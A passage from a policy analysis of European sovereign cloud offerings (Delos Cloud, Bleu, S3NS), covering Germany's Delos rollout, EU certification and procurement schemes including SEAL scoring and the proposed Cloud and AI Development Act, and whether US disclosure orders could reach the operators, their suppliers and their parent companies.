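Delos has missed its original timetable. When it signed the contracts in September 2024, it promised basic Azure services for evaluation in the first half of 2025 and Microsoft 365 in the second half. The aim was to offer German authorities a sovereign cloud "from 2025". In early 2025, the interior ministry said that Delos would not be ready for use before the first quarter of 2027 and that the second of two test phases would end in late 2026, according to heise online's *Digital sovereignty*.

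Events since then fit the ministry's dates better than the company's. In January 2026 the data centres were in "final preparation" for production. Pilot customers include a federal employment body and a finance project in North Rhine-Westphalia, according to BTW Media. The Stuttgart state theatre began testing Office 365 and some Azure services in May 2026, and the state theatre in Karlsruhe is also involved. A theatre has to protect payroll records and donors' addresses, but these are less sensitive than the classified documents the platform was built to hold.

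Delos has been recruiting companies to help customers move. Fifteen had joined when its partner programme started in June 2026. The IT company BCC joined in October, offering migration and automated control of data, access and permissions, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *BCC ist Delos-Cloud-Partner für sichere Migration und Governance* (2026). The growing list of partners shows that consultants expect business, but not that Delos has working customers. The *Delos Cloud* page of SVA, one of the partners, still describes the platform as under evaluation by state administrations and ministries.

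The BSI appears not to have reached a final view, though this is unconfirmed. DATAGROUP, a reseller, wrote in mid-2026 that Delos meets key requirements of the BSI's "red lines", but the government had said by September 2024 that the Cloud Platform Requirements had replaced them. A buyer needs the outcome of the federal review in writing, with a list of the services it covers. The plan to run OpenAI's models on Delos depends on the same opening date.

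Delos charges German public customers 15% more than Microsoft's German list price for Azure and Microsoft 365. That is less than the reported premium for Microsoft Cloud Deutschland and at the lower end of what S3NS charges over Google's prices. Large public bodies rarely pay list price, though, so the premium they actually pay depends on how Delos's discounts compare with Microsoft's. In early 2025, the finance ministry could not say what using Delos would cost the federal government.

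### The case for continuity

The government has examined Delos partly because it already relies heavily on Microsoft software. At the end of 2025, the federal ministries and their agencies had more than 470,000 workplaces with Microsoft licences, about 250,000 of them in the defence ministry's area, according to the Bundestag's *Lizenzkosten der Bundesverwaltung für Produkte von Microsoft und anderen US-amerikanischen Techkonzernen* (2026). Most of this software runs on the government's own servers. But Microsoft has announced that it will develop its products first, or only, as cloud services, and it does not guarantee that the locally installed versions will continue in the long run. The government said in 2024 that further development of programs such as the Exchange mail server would require Azure.

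If that is right, agencies that keep Microsoft's software will eventually have to choose between Microsoft's public cloud and a German copy of it, which Delos provides. With Delos, staff keep the programs they know, and the documents, macros and specialised applications built around Office keep working. The government also says that proprietary cloud software does not necessarily threaten digital sovereignty, and that the government needs to act only where unwanted dependencies arise.

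The case for Delos is weakest in assuming that agencies urgently need a cloud. By April 2026 the government was telling the Bundestag that its standard federal workstation, the Bundesclient, does not rely on any cloud services, and that it wants 240,000 workplaces to use it by 2032. An agency on that workstation has no urgent need for Delos. Defenders of Delos can answer that Microsoft decides how long the local versions of its software last, and that a cloud takes years to build and test, so waiting until Microsoft withdraws them would be too late. This is a reasonable argument for having Delos as a backup, but a less convincing one for moving everyone to it.

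### The case against

Opponents began campaigning against Delos before it had its contracts. On 25 June 2024 the Open Source Business Alliance, an association of German open-source companies, warned in an open letter that the federal and state governments were about to agree on a wide rollout and that the Chancellery was pushing for it. Two days later the IT Planning Council, where the two levels of government coordinate their IT, held a special meeting on Delos. The government says nobody there proposed a contract or a declaration of intent, and the participants agreed that a new resolution was unnecessary.

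The council publishes only its resolutions, and the meeting's secrecy did not help. Chancellor Olaf Scholz had raised sovereign clouds with the state premiers a week before the meeting. In a later question to the Bundestag, the opposition party Die Linke counted more than 40 high-level lobby meetings that dealt explicitly with Delos. Meetings are to be expected for a project of this size, and Microsoft openly supports a multi-cloud approach for public agencies in its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Deutsche Verwaltungscloud Strategie (DVS)* (2024). Critics object more convincingly that politicians were advertising the cloud while their own officials were supposed to be reviewing it with an open mind.

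Cost is the second complaint. Federal spending on Microsoft rose from €74 million in 2017 to €204.5 million in 2024, and press reports put the licence bill for 2025 at €481 million. The last two figures may not cover the same things, but a 15% surcharge on either would be expensive. Delos's customers pay Microsoft indirectly and take on a second supplier. heise online's *Microsoft Dependency* argues that Microsoft's bundles steer agencies towards the easiest option, and that the AI tools now built into Microsoft 365 are creating the next dependency. Delos offers the same bundle, so it does not reduce this pressure.

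Critics would rather spend the money on open-source software. The main candidate is openDesk, a package of email, documents and video calls from ZenDiS, a company that the federal government set up in December 2022 to reduce its dependence on single suppliers. The law nominally supports them. Since July 2024, federal authorities have had to give open-source software priority when they buy new programs. According to mgm's *Cloud computing in public administration*, public IT providers also have a shared marketplace, the German Administration Cloud, which has run since April 2025 with services from eleven of them.

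This alternative is still far from widespread use in the federal ministries. The foreign office reported about 12,000 workplaces that use only alternative software, while the defence and finance ministries reported none. Even the digital ministry, which is responsible for the government's IT policy, had only about 70 openDesk licences, in addition to its standard Microsoft Office. According to a question to the Bundestag, opposition members complain that the government held back funding for ZenDiS and that the states still could not join it as shareholders more than three years after its foundation. Supporters of Delos can cite the low uptake as proof that openDesk is not ready, while critics can blame it on a lack of serious effort.

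The federal government is not relying only on Microsoft. *Germany Stack* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that in May 2026 it awarded contracts worth around €250 million for a federal AI cloud to two consortia, neither of which includes a big American cloud company. One consists of T-Systems, the former trustee of Microsoft Cloud Deutschland, and SAP, the owner of Delos. The other includes SVA, which helps customers move to Delos. SAP and SVA would profit from a large migration to Delos, but they will also earn money if the ministries decide against it.

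## The EU's attempts at a common standard

France and Germany test cloud services differently, so a company that wants public-sector customers in both countries has to pass both tests. The EU has worked on a common standard in three forms: a cybersecurity certificate (EUCS), a scoring method for the European Commission's own purchases, and a proposed law, the Cloud and AI Development Act. Only the scoring method is in use.

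### EUCS and the dispute over immunity

Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the Commission can create security certificates that every member state recognises. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafted one for cloud services. The first version, *EUCS* (2020), had three assurance levels. "Basic" covers common, well-known attacks, "substantial" covers attackers with limited skills, and "high" covers attackers with the skills and money of a state. A company's ownership did not affect which level it could reach.

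From 2022 France pressed for immunity requirements at the top level, much like those in SecNumCloud. The provider would need its headquarters in the EU, and no company from outside the EU could control it. Italy and Spain supported France, and Germany did so at first. France argued that a certificate for resisting hostile states means little if a foreign court can order the provider to hand over the same data. An EU certificate replaces national schemes that cover the same ground, so France also risked losing SecNumCloud to a version without immunity requirements.

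The Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland led the opposition. They argued that the requirements would raise prices and narrow the choice of provider without stopping hackers, and that ministers should settle the matter openly because it was political, rather than leave it to certification experts. CCIA Europe and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represent large US technology companies, called the requirements discriminatory. The opponents had a good point about procedure, since a technical annex is an odd place to decide who may sell to European governments. They were less convincing on substance, because a customer loses control of its data whether a foreign government obtains it through hacking or a warrant.

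A 2023 draft confined the immunity requirements to a new tier above the existing top level. In March 2024 another draft dropped them and required providers only to disclose where they keep data and which countries' laws apply to them. Airbus, Deutsche Telekom, Orange and other European companies protested in an open letter. Orange owns half of Bleu, and the new draft removed one of Bleu's selling points. Bleu, S3NS and Delos Cloud could have sought the top level under the French-backed text, but Microsoft and Google could have sought it in their own names only under the 2024 text, which opened it to all five.

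The member states remained divided, and the Commission adopted neither version. It turned to revising the Cybersecurity Act. Le Monde Informatique's *Le règlement européen sur le cloud et l'IA s'inspire du SecNumCloud* reports that the revision, proposed in early 2026, left out protection from foreign law, which disappointed French providers with the SecNumCloud label. In June the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) announced that work on EUCS would resume. The Commission had concluded from the dispute that cybersecurity and sovereignty need separate rules, so EUCS is likely to return as a purely technical certificate.

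Both sides in the EUCS dispute argued about who could compel a provider to hand over data. They paid little attention to the risk that an operator's supplier might stop delivering updates.

### The Cloud Sovereignty Framework

In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids to supply sovereign cloud services to the EU's institutions and agencies. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) set out how the Commission would compare them. Evaluators examine each bid against eight objectives, from ownership to energy use, and produce a level and a score.

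The level, called SEAL (Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level), runs from 0 to 4:

- SEAL-0: parties outside the EU have exclusive control, under non-EU law.
- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce.
- SEAL-2: EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends materially on non-EU companies.
- SEAL-3: non-EU companies have only marginal control.
- SEAL-4: the EU has complete control, and no critical dependency remains.

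The buyer sets a minimum level and rejects any bid that misses it on even one objective. A service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any of the eight, according to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*. The score then ranks the bids that are left. For each objective, evaluators divide the points earned by the maximum, multiply the result by a weight, and add up the eight results:

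Sovereignty Score = sum of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

Abilian, a French open-source publisher, has applied this method to S3NS using public information. The Commission had no part in Abilian's marks, which are shown multiplied out in the last column below.

| Objective | Weight | Abilian's unofficial points for S3NS | Unofficial level | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
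| Strategic (ownership, funding, continuity) | 15% | 730 of 1,000 | SEAL-2 | 10.95 |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | 752 of 1,002 | SEAL-2 | 7.50 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 750 of 1,000 | SEAL-2 | 7.50 |
| Operational | 15% | 792 of 1,002 | SEAL-3 | 11.86 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 432 of 1,001 | SEAL-2 | 8.63 |
| Technology | 15% | 450 of 1,000 | SEAL-2 | 6.75 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 786 of 1,001 | SEAL-3 | 7.85 |
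| Environment | 5% | 500 of 1,000 | SEAL-2 | 2.50 |

S3NS scores about 63.5 out of 100 in total, and its overall level is SEAL-2. It does worst on supply chain, which has the greatest weight, because Google writes the software and controls its release. Abilian's equally unofficial marks for Bleu give about 59.9 and the same level. Bleu loses points because Microsoft owns essentially all the intellectual property in the platform and because Abilian found no SecNumCloud qualification to credit.

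Some of Abilian's marks look generous. It awards S3NS full points for customers' exclusive control of encryption keys, although S3NS holds the keys on its qualified service. It also awards full points for protection from export controls, although the service needs Google's updates. Without the export control points, S3NS's score would fall by about 1.7.

SEAL-2 still seems right for Bleu and S3NS. The Commission's guidance describes a SEAL-2 service as one that keeps running after a break with its technology supplier but no longer receives updates or security fixes. SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee of continuity and mostly open-source software with mainly European contributors. Microsoft's and Google's products do not meet the software requirement. Delos Cloud would probably reach SEAL-2 for the same reasons once it opens.

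The framework treats disclosure and dependence separately. Its legal objective covers the routes by which foreign authorities could obtain data. The ability to keep operating without the supplier falls mainly under the strategic and operational objectives, although exposure to export controls also appears under the legal one. A strong result on disclosure can offset a weak one on dependence in the score but not in the SEAL level, so the SEAL level is a better guide for a buyer to the risk of a cut-off.

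### The Commission's own purchase

The tender was worth €180 million, according to Peter Pitkin, who has written a guide for financial institutions on the framework. The Commission set the minimum at SEAL-2, which is low enough to admit European operators of American software, and has since completed the tender. Abilian describes S3NS as a winner in EU sovereign cloud tenders, without naming the tender or the other winners. If Abilian means this tender, the result is consistent with the SEAL-2 minimum.

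The evaluators had to check 43 questions, 19 of them separately for each technical layer, such as storage, networking and security. They looked at the bidders' subcontractors and suppliers as well as the bidders. In its guidance, the Commission admits that checking the bidders' own declarations took considerable effort. It also found SEAL-4 of little use for now because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. It suggests relaxing that level at least temporarily.

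The framework binds only bidders in tenders that use it. Another public body can adopt it, change the points for each answer, or ignore it.

### The four levels of the Cloud and AI Development Act

The act that the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026 would oblige public bodies to buy cloud services with a recognised assurance level. Julie Latawiec of Cloud Temple, a French provider with SecNumCloud-qualified services, told Le Monde Informatique that the proposal's French inspiration was plain. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contain the criteria:

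| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the provider from outside the EU | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Barred, except from countries the Commission approves | Barred |
| Foreign law | No general safeguard against foreign orders | Foreign-controlled providers must prevent foreign access, disruption and the enforcement of foreign sanctions | The same safeguards for providers from approved countries | No exception for approved countries |
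| Licensed non-EU software | No audit or migration plan | Blocks on remote tampering, source code audits of security-relevant parts, a migration plan | As level 2 | No non-EU company may control the software's development or maintenance |
| Staff | No nationality rule | EU citizens if the customer requires it | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Who checks | The provider assesses itself | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |

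The criteria do not cover hardware, so a provider can reach level 4 with American chips. All four levels require customer data to stay in the EU, but a public body can waive this at the first three. Level 4 applies the rule only to data that a risk assessment finds sensitive.

Level 2 is hard to interpret. CISPE, the association of European cloud companies, says in *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026) that almost any vendor could reach it, and wants to stop anyone calling levels 1 and 2 "sovereign". In Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*, lawyers expect a US provider to have to ring-fence its European business to a significant degree. The text supports the lawyers' reading, because a US parent must obey US sanctions and its European subsidiary would have to show that the parent could not pass the order on. Much would depend on the auditor,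 whom the provider chooses and pays.

Level 3 is effectively closed to a US company acting alone. The Commission can approve a country only if that country has a data protection adequacy decision, cannot compel providers to disrupt a service or apply its sanctions, and keeps its cloud market open to EU companies. The United States has an adequacy decision for certified companies, but it also has the CLOUD Act, sanctions and export controls. Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, wants to remove the exception for approved countries.

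### Where the licensed operators would land

Bleu, S3NS and Delos Cloud cannot reach level 4, because Microsoft and Google decide how their software develops and which faults to fix first. Level 3 is plausible for all three, since European companies control them. An American fund with 30% of an operator would break SecNumCloud's ownership cap, but it would break the act's rule only if it had control. Auditors would look for vetoes, board seats and influence through commercial links, which could include a software licence. An auditor who followed the Commission's merger decision on Bleu would accept Bleu's ownership.

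Technical support could be a bigger obstacle. At level 3, only EU residents working in the EU may provide it, and no outside company that provides it may be under non-EU control. Level 3 therefore appears to rule out the supervised help from Microsoft that SecNumCloud allows, even from Microsoft specialists in Paris. Bleu and S3NS would also have to check that all their staff are EU citizens, which French rules do not require.

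The operators' position also depends on whether Microsoft or Google counts as a subcontractor. At levels 3 and 4, the ownership rules cover only subcontractors that may need access to classified or sensitive information, so they exclude a licensor that never sees the data. CISPE calls this a loophole through which a European reseller could launder a foreign service. But level 2 defines subcontractors more broadly, to include any direct contractor that helps provide and deliver the service, and a level 3 provider must also meet every level 2 criterion. If that definition covered Microsoft, Bleu would need proof that Microsoft could not disrupt the service. The Commission's purchasing guidance, however, treats companies that only deliver software as suppliers, separate from subcontractors. The final act would need to specify which rule applies.

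The act separates disclosure from dependence more clearly than EUCS did. Member states must weigh unlawful access and service disruption as distinct risks, and the criteria for foreign-controlled providers list them separately. But the strict duty to prevent disruption applies to providers under foreign control. A European operator of licensed software must have blocks on remote interference, code audits and a plan for moving to other software if a foreign state imposes restrictions. It does not have to show that the service would keep running while customers moved. SecNumCloud's autonomy clause is stronger on this point.

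### Which purchases the act would bind

Every EU institution and public body buying cloud services for its own use would need at least level 1. Member states would have to identify the activities that matter to public order, in fields such as defence, justice, policing and health, and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule an assignment it considered too low. The Commission ties the scheme to public order because the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement allows exceptions on that ground.

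Most purchases would stay at level 1, and a European subsidiary of Microsoft could probably declare itself compliant with that level. Mondaq expects about a fifth of public-sector workloads to need level 2. ICLE, a US research centre for law and economics, cites a Commission estimate that about 10% of public-sector use cases would need the highest levels. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts the most critical tier, which includes defence, at roughly 1%.

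ICLE objects that these shares may grow and that no major provider can honestly promise freedom from foreign supply chains. The supply-chain objection is overstated for chips, which the criteria leave out, but it is a serious objection to the software rule at level 4. CISPE, by contrast, worries that buyers would choose foreign providers out of habit, because the act would not require them even to look for a European alternative. Buyers could also depart from the required level if no adequate recognised service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bid, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more.

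Recognition would hold throughout the EU. The provider's home authority would assess the evidence within 60 days, and the other states would have another 60 to object. If they could not agree, the Commission could decide. France could therefore challenge a German decision to recognise Delos Cloud, but could not ignore it the way it ignores C5. S3NS, which already sells abroad, would gain more from this than Bleu, whose Microsoft licence restricts it to French customers and their EU subsidiaries.

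As of December 2026, the act is still a proposal. The Parliament and the Council, where the member states vote, decide on equal terms, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The governments that fought over immunity in EUCS will therefore have to settle the ownership rule at level 3, this time in public legislation. The Commission has budgeted for a start-up period from 2028 to 2030. Member states would have a year after the act took effect to assess their risks, and a body that had to change provider would then have up to 12 more months to do so. If the act took effect in early 2028, a ministry using an American cloud for sensitive work might not have to leave until early 2030.

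## Would a US disclosure order reach the operators?

A US court asked to order disclosure of a file stored on Bleu, S3NS or Delos Cloud would consider whether it has jurisdiction over the company named in the order, and whether that company has possession, custody or control of the file. SecNumCloud and the other European criteria determine which clouds a ministry may buy, but US judges don't have to apply them.

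The supplier is clearly under US jurisdiction but should have no copy of the file and no means of getting one. The operator has the file and usually the keys, but does business in Europe. The operator's parent companies are an intermediate case, because they own the operator and some of them earn a great deal in the United States.

### Legal right and practical ability

The CLOUD Act does not define possession, custody or control, so Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues*, look to the federal rules on evidence in civil and criminal trials, which use the same words and have produced decades of case law. Possession and custody rarely cause disputes, since a company either holds a document or doesn't. In a 2019 case in Alaska, Xerox ran a database for the state government, and a federal court found that this was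 enough to require Xerox to produce the records over the state's objection. Bleu, S3NS and Delos hold their customers' data in much the same way.

US courts define control of a document in two ways. Under the stricter reading, a company controls a document only if it has a legal right to obtain it. In *Gerling* (1988), a federal appeals court refused to make a subsidiary produce its foreign parent's records, even though the two companies shared an executive, because he did not hold power over the parent's records on the subsidiary's behalf. Under the looser reading, the practical ability to obtain the document is enough. In an early example, a 1959 ruling against First National City Bank of New York, the court reasoned that an officer who could have a branch's records sent to head office for business purposes could also have them sent for the government.

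Later cases show which facts matter under the looser reading. In *Orthoarm v. Forestadent* (2007), a court ordered a US subsidiary to produce its German parent's documents because the two had overlapping management and the subsidiary had previously obtained the parent's documents on request. In *Zenith v. Vizio* (2009), another court refused a similar request because the subsidiary had no access to the parent's documents in the ordinary course of business.

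Hemmings and colleagues combine the two readings in a graph, with legal control on one axis and day-to-day control on the other. Complete control of either kind is usually enough for a court to order production, and partial control of both may be enough too. They offer the graph only as an aid to understanding. Their account is more cautious than *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, which also lists a parent's "operational leverage" over another company among the grounds on which courts have ordered production. A software supplier has a great deal of leverage over an operator, so this wording would matter if a court applied it outside a corporate group.

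In its 2019 paper on the CLOUD Act, the US Justice Department wrote that the analysis of jurisdiction and control stays the same regardless of corporate structure. Hemmings and colleagues disagree, because courts treat a request to a parent for its subsidiary's data differently from a request to a subsidiary for its parent's data. A parent almost certainly controls the data of a wholly owned subsidiary, but a subsidiary controls its parent's data only if further facts show it, such as shared managers or routine access. Hemmings and colleagues add that a court may demand stronger proof of control when the company receiving the order is a service provider and not itself under investigation.

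### Jurisdiction over foreign companies

A US court can have two kinds of jurisdiction over a company. General jurisdiction covers any dispute, but a court has it only where the company is "essentially at home", which normally means where it is incorporated or has its main place of business. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the plaintiffs sued the German carmaker in California over its Argentine subsidiary's alleged part in human rights abuses under the military junta. Daimler's US subsidiary sold cars in California, but the Supreme Court held that this did not make Daimler at home there.

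Specific jurisdiction covers disputes that arise from a company's own dealings with the United States, and a small amount of business can be enough. In *Plixer v. Scrutinizer* (2018), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, held that a US court could hear a claim connected with a German software company's US business. Scrutinizer had no US office or staff and charged in euros, but it had 156 US customers, who paid it a little under $200,000, and it did nothing to keep Americans off its website.

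Two European governments have commissioned advice on how these rules apply to cloud companies. *Application of the CLOUD Act to EU Entities* (Ramos, Maciejewski and Jongen, 2022), written for the Dutch cybersecurity centre, advises that the act can reach an EU company that has no US office. To avoid it completely, the company must have no US parent, sell nothing to US customers and have no other substantial US contacts. It must also have no corporate link to any other company with a US presence, unless that company lacks possession, custody or control of the data stored in the EU.

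Scholars at the University of Cologne wrote the other opinion in 2025 for Germany's interior ministry. It became public that December after a freedom-of-information request, as heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reported. The scholars think a US branch would probably bring a European company under US jurisdiction, while a US subsidiary alone would not give a court general jurisdiction over its parent. They take *Plixer* as a warning that serving American customers may be enough for jurisdiction, but they mistakenly attribute the ruling to the Supreme Court, which overstates its authority.

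Some shorter accounts drop these distinctions. Skadden (2019), a US law firm, wrote that all email and cloud storage providers with US operations must disclose the data they control. Senator Olivia Richard's report (2025) on the procurement bill that Latombe later took up in the Assemblée nationale includes non-American companies with American customers among those covered. Both statements are right about the risk but too broad as law. Under *Plixer*, selling software to a customer in Boston exposes a company to claims about those sales, but a warrant for a French ministry's file in a French data centre does not concern those sales.

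Prosecutors can also reach a foreign company the older way, by subpoenaing its US branch. In the early 1980s a grand jury subpoenaed the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for customers' records in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank argued that foreign secrecy laws barred it from complying, but the court held it in contempt, and the appeals court upheld the order. Serving the branch counted as serving the bank because they were the same company. An operator can avoid this risk by not opening a US branch.

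### The supplier

If the separation works as the operators describe it, Microsoft and Google have no possession or custody of a customer's file, so a prosecutor would have to prove control. Ownership would be weak evidence of it. Microsoft owns no part of Bleu or Delos, and Patience estimates Google's stake in S3NS at about 20%. Hemmings and colleagues suggest that courts might borrow from US banking law, which treats 25% of the voting shares as control and presumes that less than 5% is not. Google's estimated stake falls between these thresholds, and SecNumCloud's 24% cap keeps any single non-EU shareholder just under the higher one. Hemmings and colleagues also say that even 25% may be too little if a majority owner opposes the handover, as Thales surely would.

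Contracts and habits matter more. A licence that entitled Microsoft to inspect customer data on demand would give it a legal right to the data, even if it never used that right. The European Commission blacked out much of Bleu's contract in its merger decision, so outsiders cannot rule out such a clause, though it would violate SecNumCloud. On practical ability, Hemmings and colleagues describe a US contractor that has permission to use a client's database in Britain but has never opened it. They think a court would be far less likely to find that this contractor controls the data than one that handles it routinely.

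Supervised support sessions raise the same issue of control. A Google engineer who views a customer's system once in three years, with an S3NS employee watching, has very little control. Weekly sessions would give a prosecutor some basis for arguing that Google has it. The operators therefore have a legal reason, as well as a security one, to keep such sessions rare and to ensure that whatever the supplier receives from them is deleted.

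A supplier may also argue that the CLOUD Act does not apply to it because it is not acting as a cloud provider in this role. The Cologne scholars explain that a company can be a provider for one piece of information and not for another. Microsoft provides a service to the customers of its public cloud, whereas a ministry on Bleu has its contract and accounts with Bleu. This argument is good, but it would not defeat an ordinary grand jury subpoena, which does not depend on the recipient being a cloud provider.

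### Can a supplier lock itself out?

The Dutch and German opinions differ on whether a US company escapes a disclosure order by making itself unable to comply. Ramos and colleagues point out that the CLOUD Act is "encryption-neutral" and does not require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data. If a provider stores encrypted files without the keys, it may be hard to establish that the provider has possession, custody or control of anything the warrant covers.

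The Cologne scholars agree that a provider without the keys would probably fall outside the wording of the law. But they doubt it would be safe, because US procedure requires companies to preserve evidence once they have reason to expect a case. Prosecutors can also order a provider to preserve particular records. A provider that regularly receives warrants and then gives up its own access to the data could face fines or criminal sanctions.

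datenrecht, a Swiss website on data law, condenses this into the statement that technical separation offers hardly any reliable protection. That goes further than the opinion does. The duty to preserve evidence applies to evidence a company has. Microsoft would be in trouble if it learned of an investigation and then destroyed its only key to a suspect's mailbox. It is much harder to see how it could fail to preserve files that have only ever been on Bleu's servers. The Cologne warning applies best to a US company that runs a European cloud itself and gives up its own access, and only weakly to a licensor that never had any.

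### The operator

Bleu, S3NS and Delos possess the data, so whether a US disclosure order would reach them depends only on jurisdiction. Bleu's chief executive refuses customers from outside the EU for this reason, and Delos sells only to German public bodies. S3NS sells to companies elsewhere in Europe, which creates no obvious contact with the US.

Each operator has one substantial American relationship, its licence. Ramos and colleagues list working with US service providers among the factors that courts consider. The Supreme Court considered a comparable relationship in *Helicopteros* (1984), where a Colombian company had paid a Texas manufacturer substantial sums for helicopters, equipment and training, and had sent staff to Texas to train. The Court held that this did not give Texas general jurisdiction over the company. By the same logic, buying software from Microsoft does not give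 an American court jurisdiction over Bleu in a case about someone else's email, though a dispute over unpaid licence fees would be different.

An order could also target an employee. Ramos and colleagues advise European companies not to give US nationals access to sensitive data, because Americans abroad remain subject to some US legal duties. Delos requires German staff, which largely addresses this risk except for dual nationals. SecNumCloud has no nationality rule, so Bleu and S3NS have to manage the risk through hiring or access limits.

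The legal definition of a communications provider is wider for intelligence orders. According to the Cologne opinion, the surveillance court rejected a section 702 directive to a cloud data centre in 2022 because the company did not meet the definition. Congress responded in 2024 by extending it to any other service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as restaurants and homes. According to the opinion, the new definition undoubtedly covers cloud data centres, but it is hard to see how the US could enforce a directive against a company with no US presence, because contempt penalties would be ineffective.

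According to a JD Supra summary of an opinion written for Germany's data protection authorities, data held abroad exclusively by non-Americans may fall outside section 702. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, would then apply. It lets US agencies collect communications abroad without the help or knowledge of the company that stores them. Only an operator's technical security, not its legal position, can protect against that kind of collection.

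### SAP, Thales, Orange and Capgemini

The parents own the operators, so a court could more easily find that they control the operators' data than that the suppliers do. Delos, which SAP wholly owns, is the clearest case. Hemmings and colleagues think a court would almost certainly find that a parent controls the data of a wholly owned subsidiary. Delos is also a GmbH, a German company form whose owners can give its managing directors binding instructions, so SAP has something close to a legal right to what Delos holds. But the directors can refuse unlawful instructions, and an instruction to send a ministry's files to a US prosecutor would probably be unlawful.

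Thales is in nearly the same position as SAP because it controls S3NS, though Google also holds a stake. Orange and Capgemini each own half of Bleu, so either can veto the other's proposals, but neither can order Bleu to hand over data if the other objects. A US court might find that neither controls the data alone, or it might order both to cooperate. Joint ownership therefore protects Bleu somewhat better than SAP's sole ownership protects Delos, though no court has ruled on such a case.

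A prosecutor would still need jurisdiction over the parent. All four parents are European companies, and under *Daimler* their US subsidiaries do not make them at home in the United States. A New York listing, which Orange still had when Bleu opened, subjects a company to US securities regulation but does not make it at home there either. Specific jurisdiction also looks doubtful, because a warrant for a ministry's file would not arise from SAP's sales of accounting software in Ohio.

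The prosecutor could instead serve SAP's US subsidiary and argue that it controls data held by another SAP subsidiary in Germany. That argument runs up the corporate chain, where the case law is weaker. *Afros v. Krauss-Maffei* (1986) does help the prosecutor, because the court found that a US subsidiary controlled its German parent's documents as the exclusive US seller of the parent's products. But that finding rested on the subsidiary's American business, and SAP's US staff have no business reason to open a German ministry's mailbox and should have no technical means of doing so.

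Under current law, an order against a parent would probably fail. But a parent has more to lose than an operator. Delos's parent, SAP, has American customers, bank accounts and employees, and a judge who took a broader view of jurisdiction could impose damaging fines long before an appeal succeeded. Delos can reduce this risk by ensuring that no one at SAP, including its board, can obtain data from Delos without the cooperation of Delos's own security-cleared staff. SecNumCloud's rules on suppliers do not directly address this risk, because they focus on non-EU companies. A ministry that buys from any of the three operators should ask for the same separation from the European parent that it expects from Microsoft or Google.

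### Microsoft's testimony and the published figures

The clearest statement about an ordinary US cloud came from Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, who testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025. The rapporteur, Dany Wattebled, asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass on French citizens' data, entrusted to it through the state's central purchasing body, without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened.

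He also said that when Microsoft receives a request, it checks the legal basis, rejects unfounded requests and asks the authorities to go to the customer instead. If it has to answer, it asks for permission to tell the customer. These safeguards are useful, but in each case a US court or agency makes the final decision. His answer concerned the cloud that Microsoft runs itself, so it is a good reason for a ministry to consider Bleu but not evidence of how well Bleu's separation works.

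Microsoft and Google both publish half-yearly counts of government requests. Microsoft's reports separate business customers with more than 50 user licences from consumers. They also count the US warrants that led it to disclose non-American businesses' content stored outside the United States. This count is the relevant one for a European ministry, because totals that include consumer accounts are a poor guide to the disclosure of official files.

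The counts have a large gap on intelligence requests. US law lets companies report these orders only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499 in a half-year, so a company that received none can publish the same figure as one that received 400. The FBI can also send national security letters, which demand subscriber and billing records without a judge's prior approval. It issued 11,158 of them in 2023, according to the Cologne opinion, and many forbade the recipient to tell the person concerned. The published figures therefore cannot prove Carniaux's assurance that no handover had happened, though it may well be true.

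### One ministry file, followed through each operator

Suppose a US prosecutor investigating bribery in an arms sale wants two internal memos about the deal. A French ministry keeps one on Bleu or S3NS, and a German ministry that took part in the sale keeps the other on Delos. The ministries would resist a direct order by claiming sovereign immunity, so the prosecutor looks for a company to serve with the order instead.

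| | Bleu | S3NS | Delos Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier the prosecutor would serve | Microsoft | Google | Microsoft |
| What the supplier could produce | Fault reports that Bleu has sent, and copies of the memo in Microsoft's own cloud | Whatever S3NS has let through to Google, such as fault reports | Technical reports that Delos has released, and copies in Microsoft's own cloud |
| Who holds the memo and usually the keys | Bleu | S3NS | Delos |
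| Parent that could instruct the operator | Orange and Capgemini, acting together | Thales | SAP |
| Main national barrier | The French blocking statute | The French blocking statute | German secrecy law |

Microsoft's lawyers would answer the first order by stating that Microsoft has no copy of the memo on Bleu and no access to one. The prosecutor could then ask the court to examine that claim. Microsoft would have to explain under oath how the licence, support and update channels work, which would be the first public test of the arrangement. None of this would matter if an official had emailed the memo to a colleague still on Microsoft's public cloud, which is the most likely way for it to reach the prosecutor.

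Google would give much the same answer about S3NS, but its shares in S3NS would also be open to argument. S3NS handles identities and billing itself, which would help Google because it could not even say which official had opened the memo. If the ministry had chosen CRYPT3NS, the weaker service on Google's ordinary cloud, Google would run the machine on which officials opened the memo, and a court could reasonably find that Google had possession of the memo.

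For Delos, the prosecutor would probably have no more success with Microsoft and might turn to SAP. The same legal obstacles apply, but Delos has published less than S3NS about its technical separation, so Microsoft would find it harder to cite public evidence of it.

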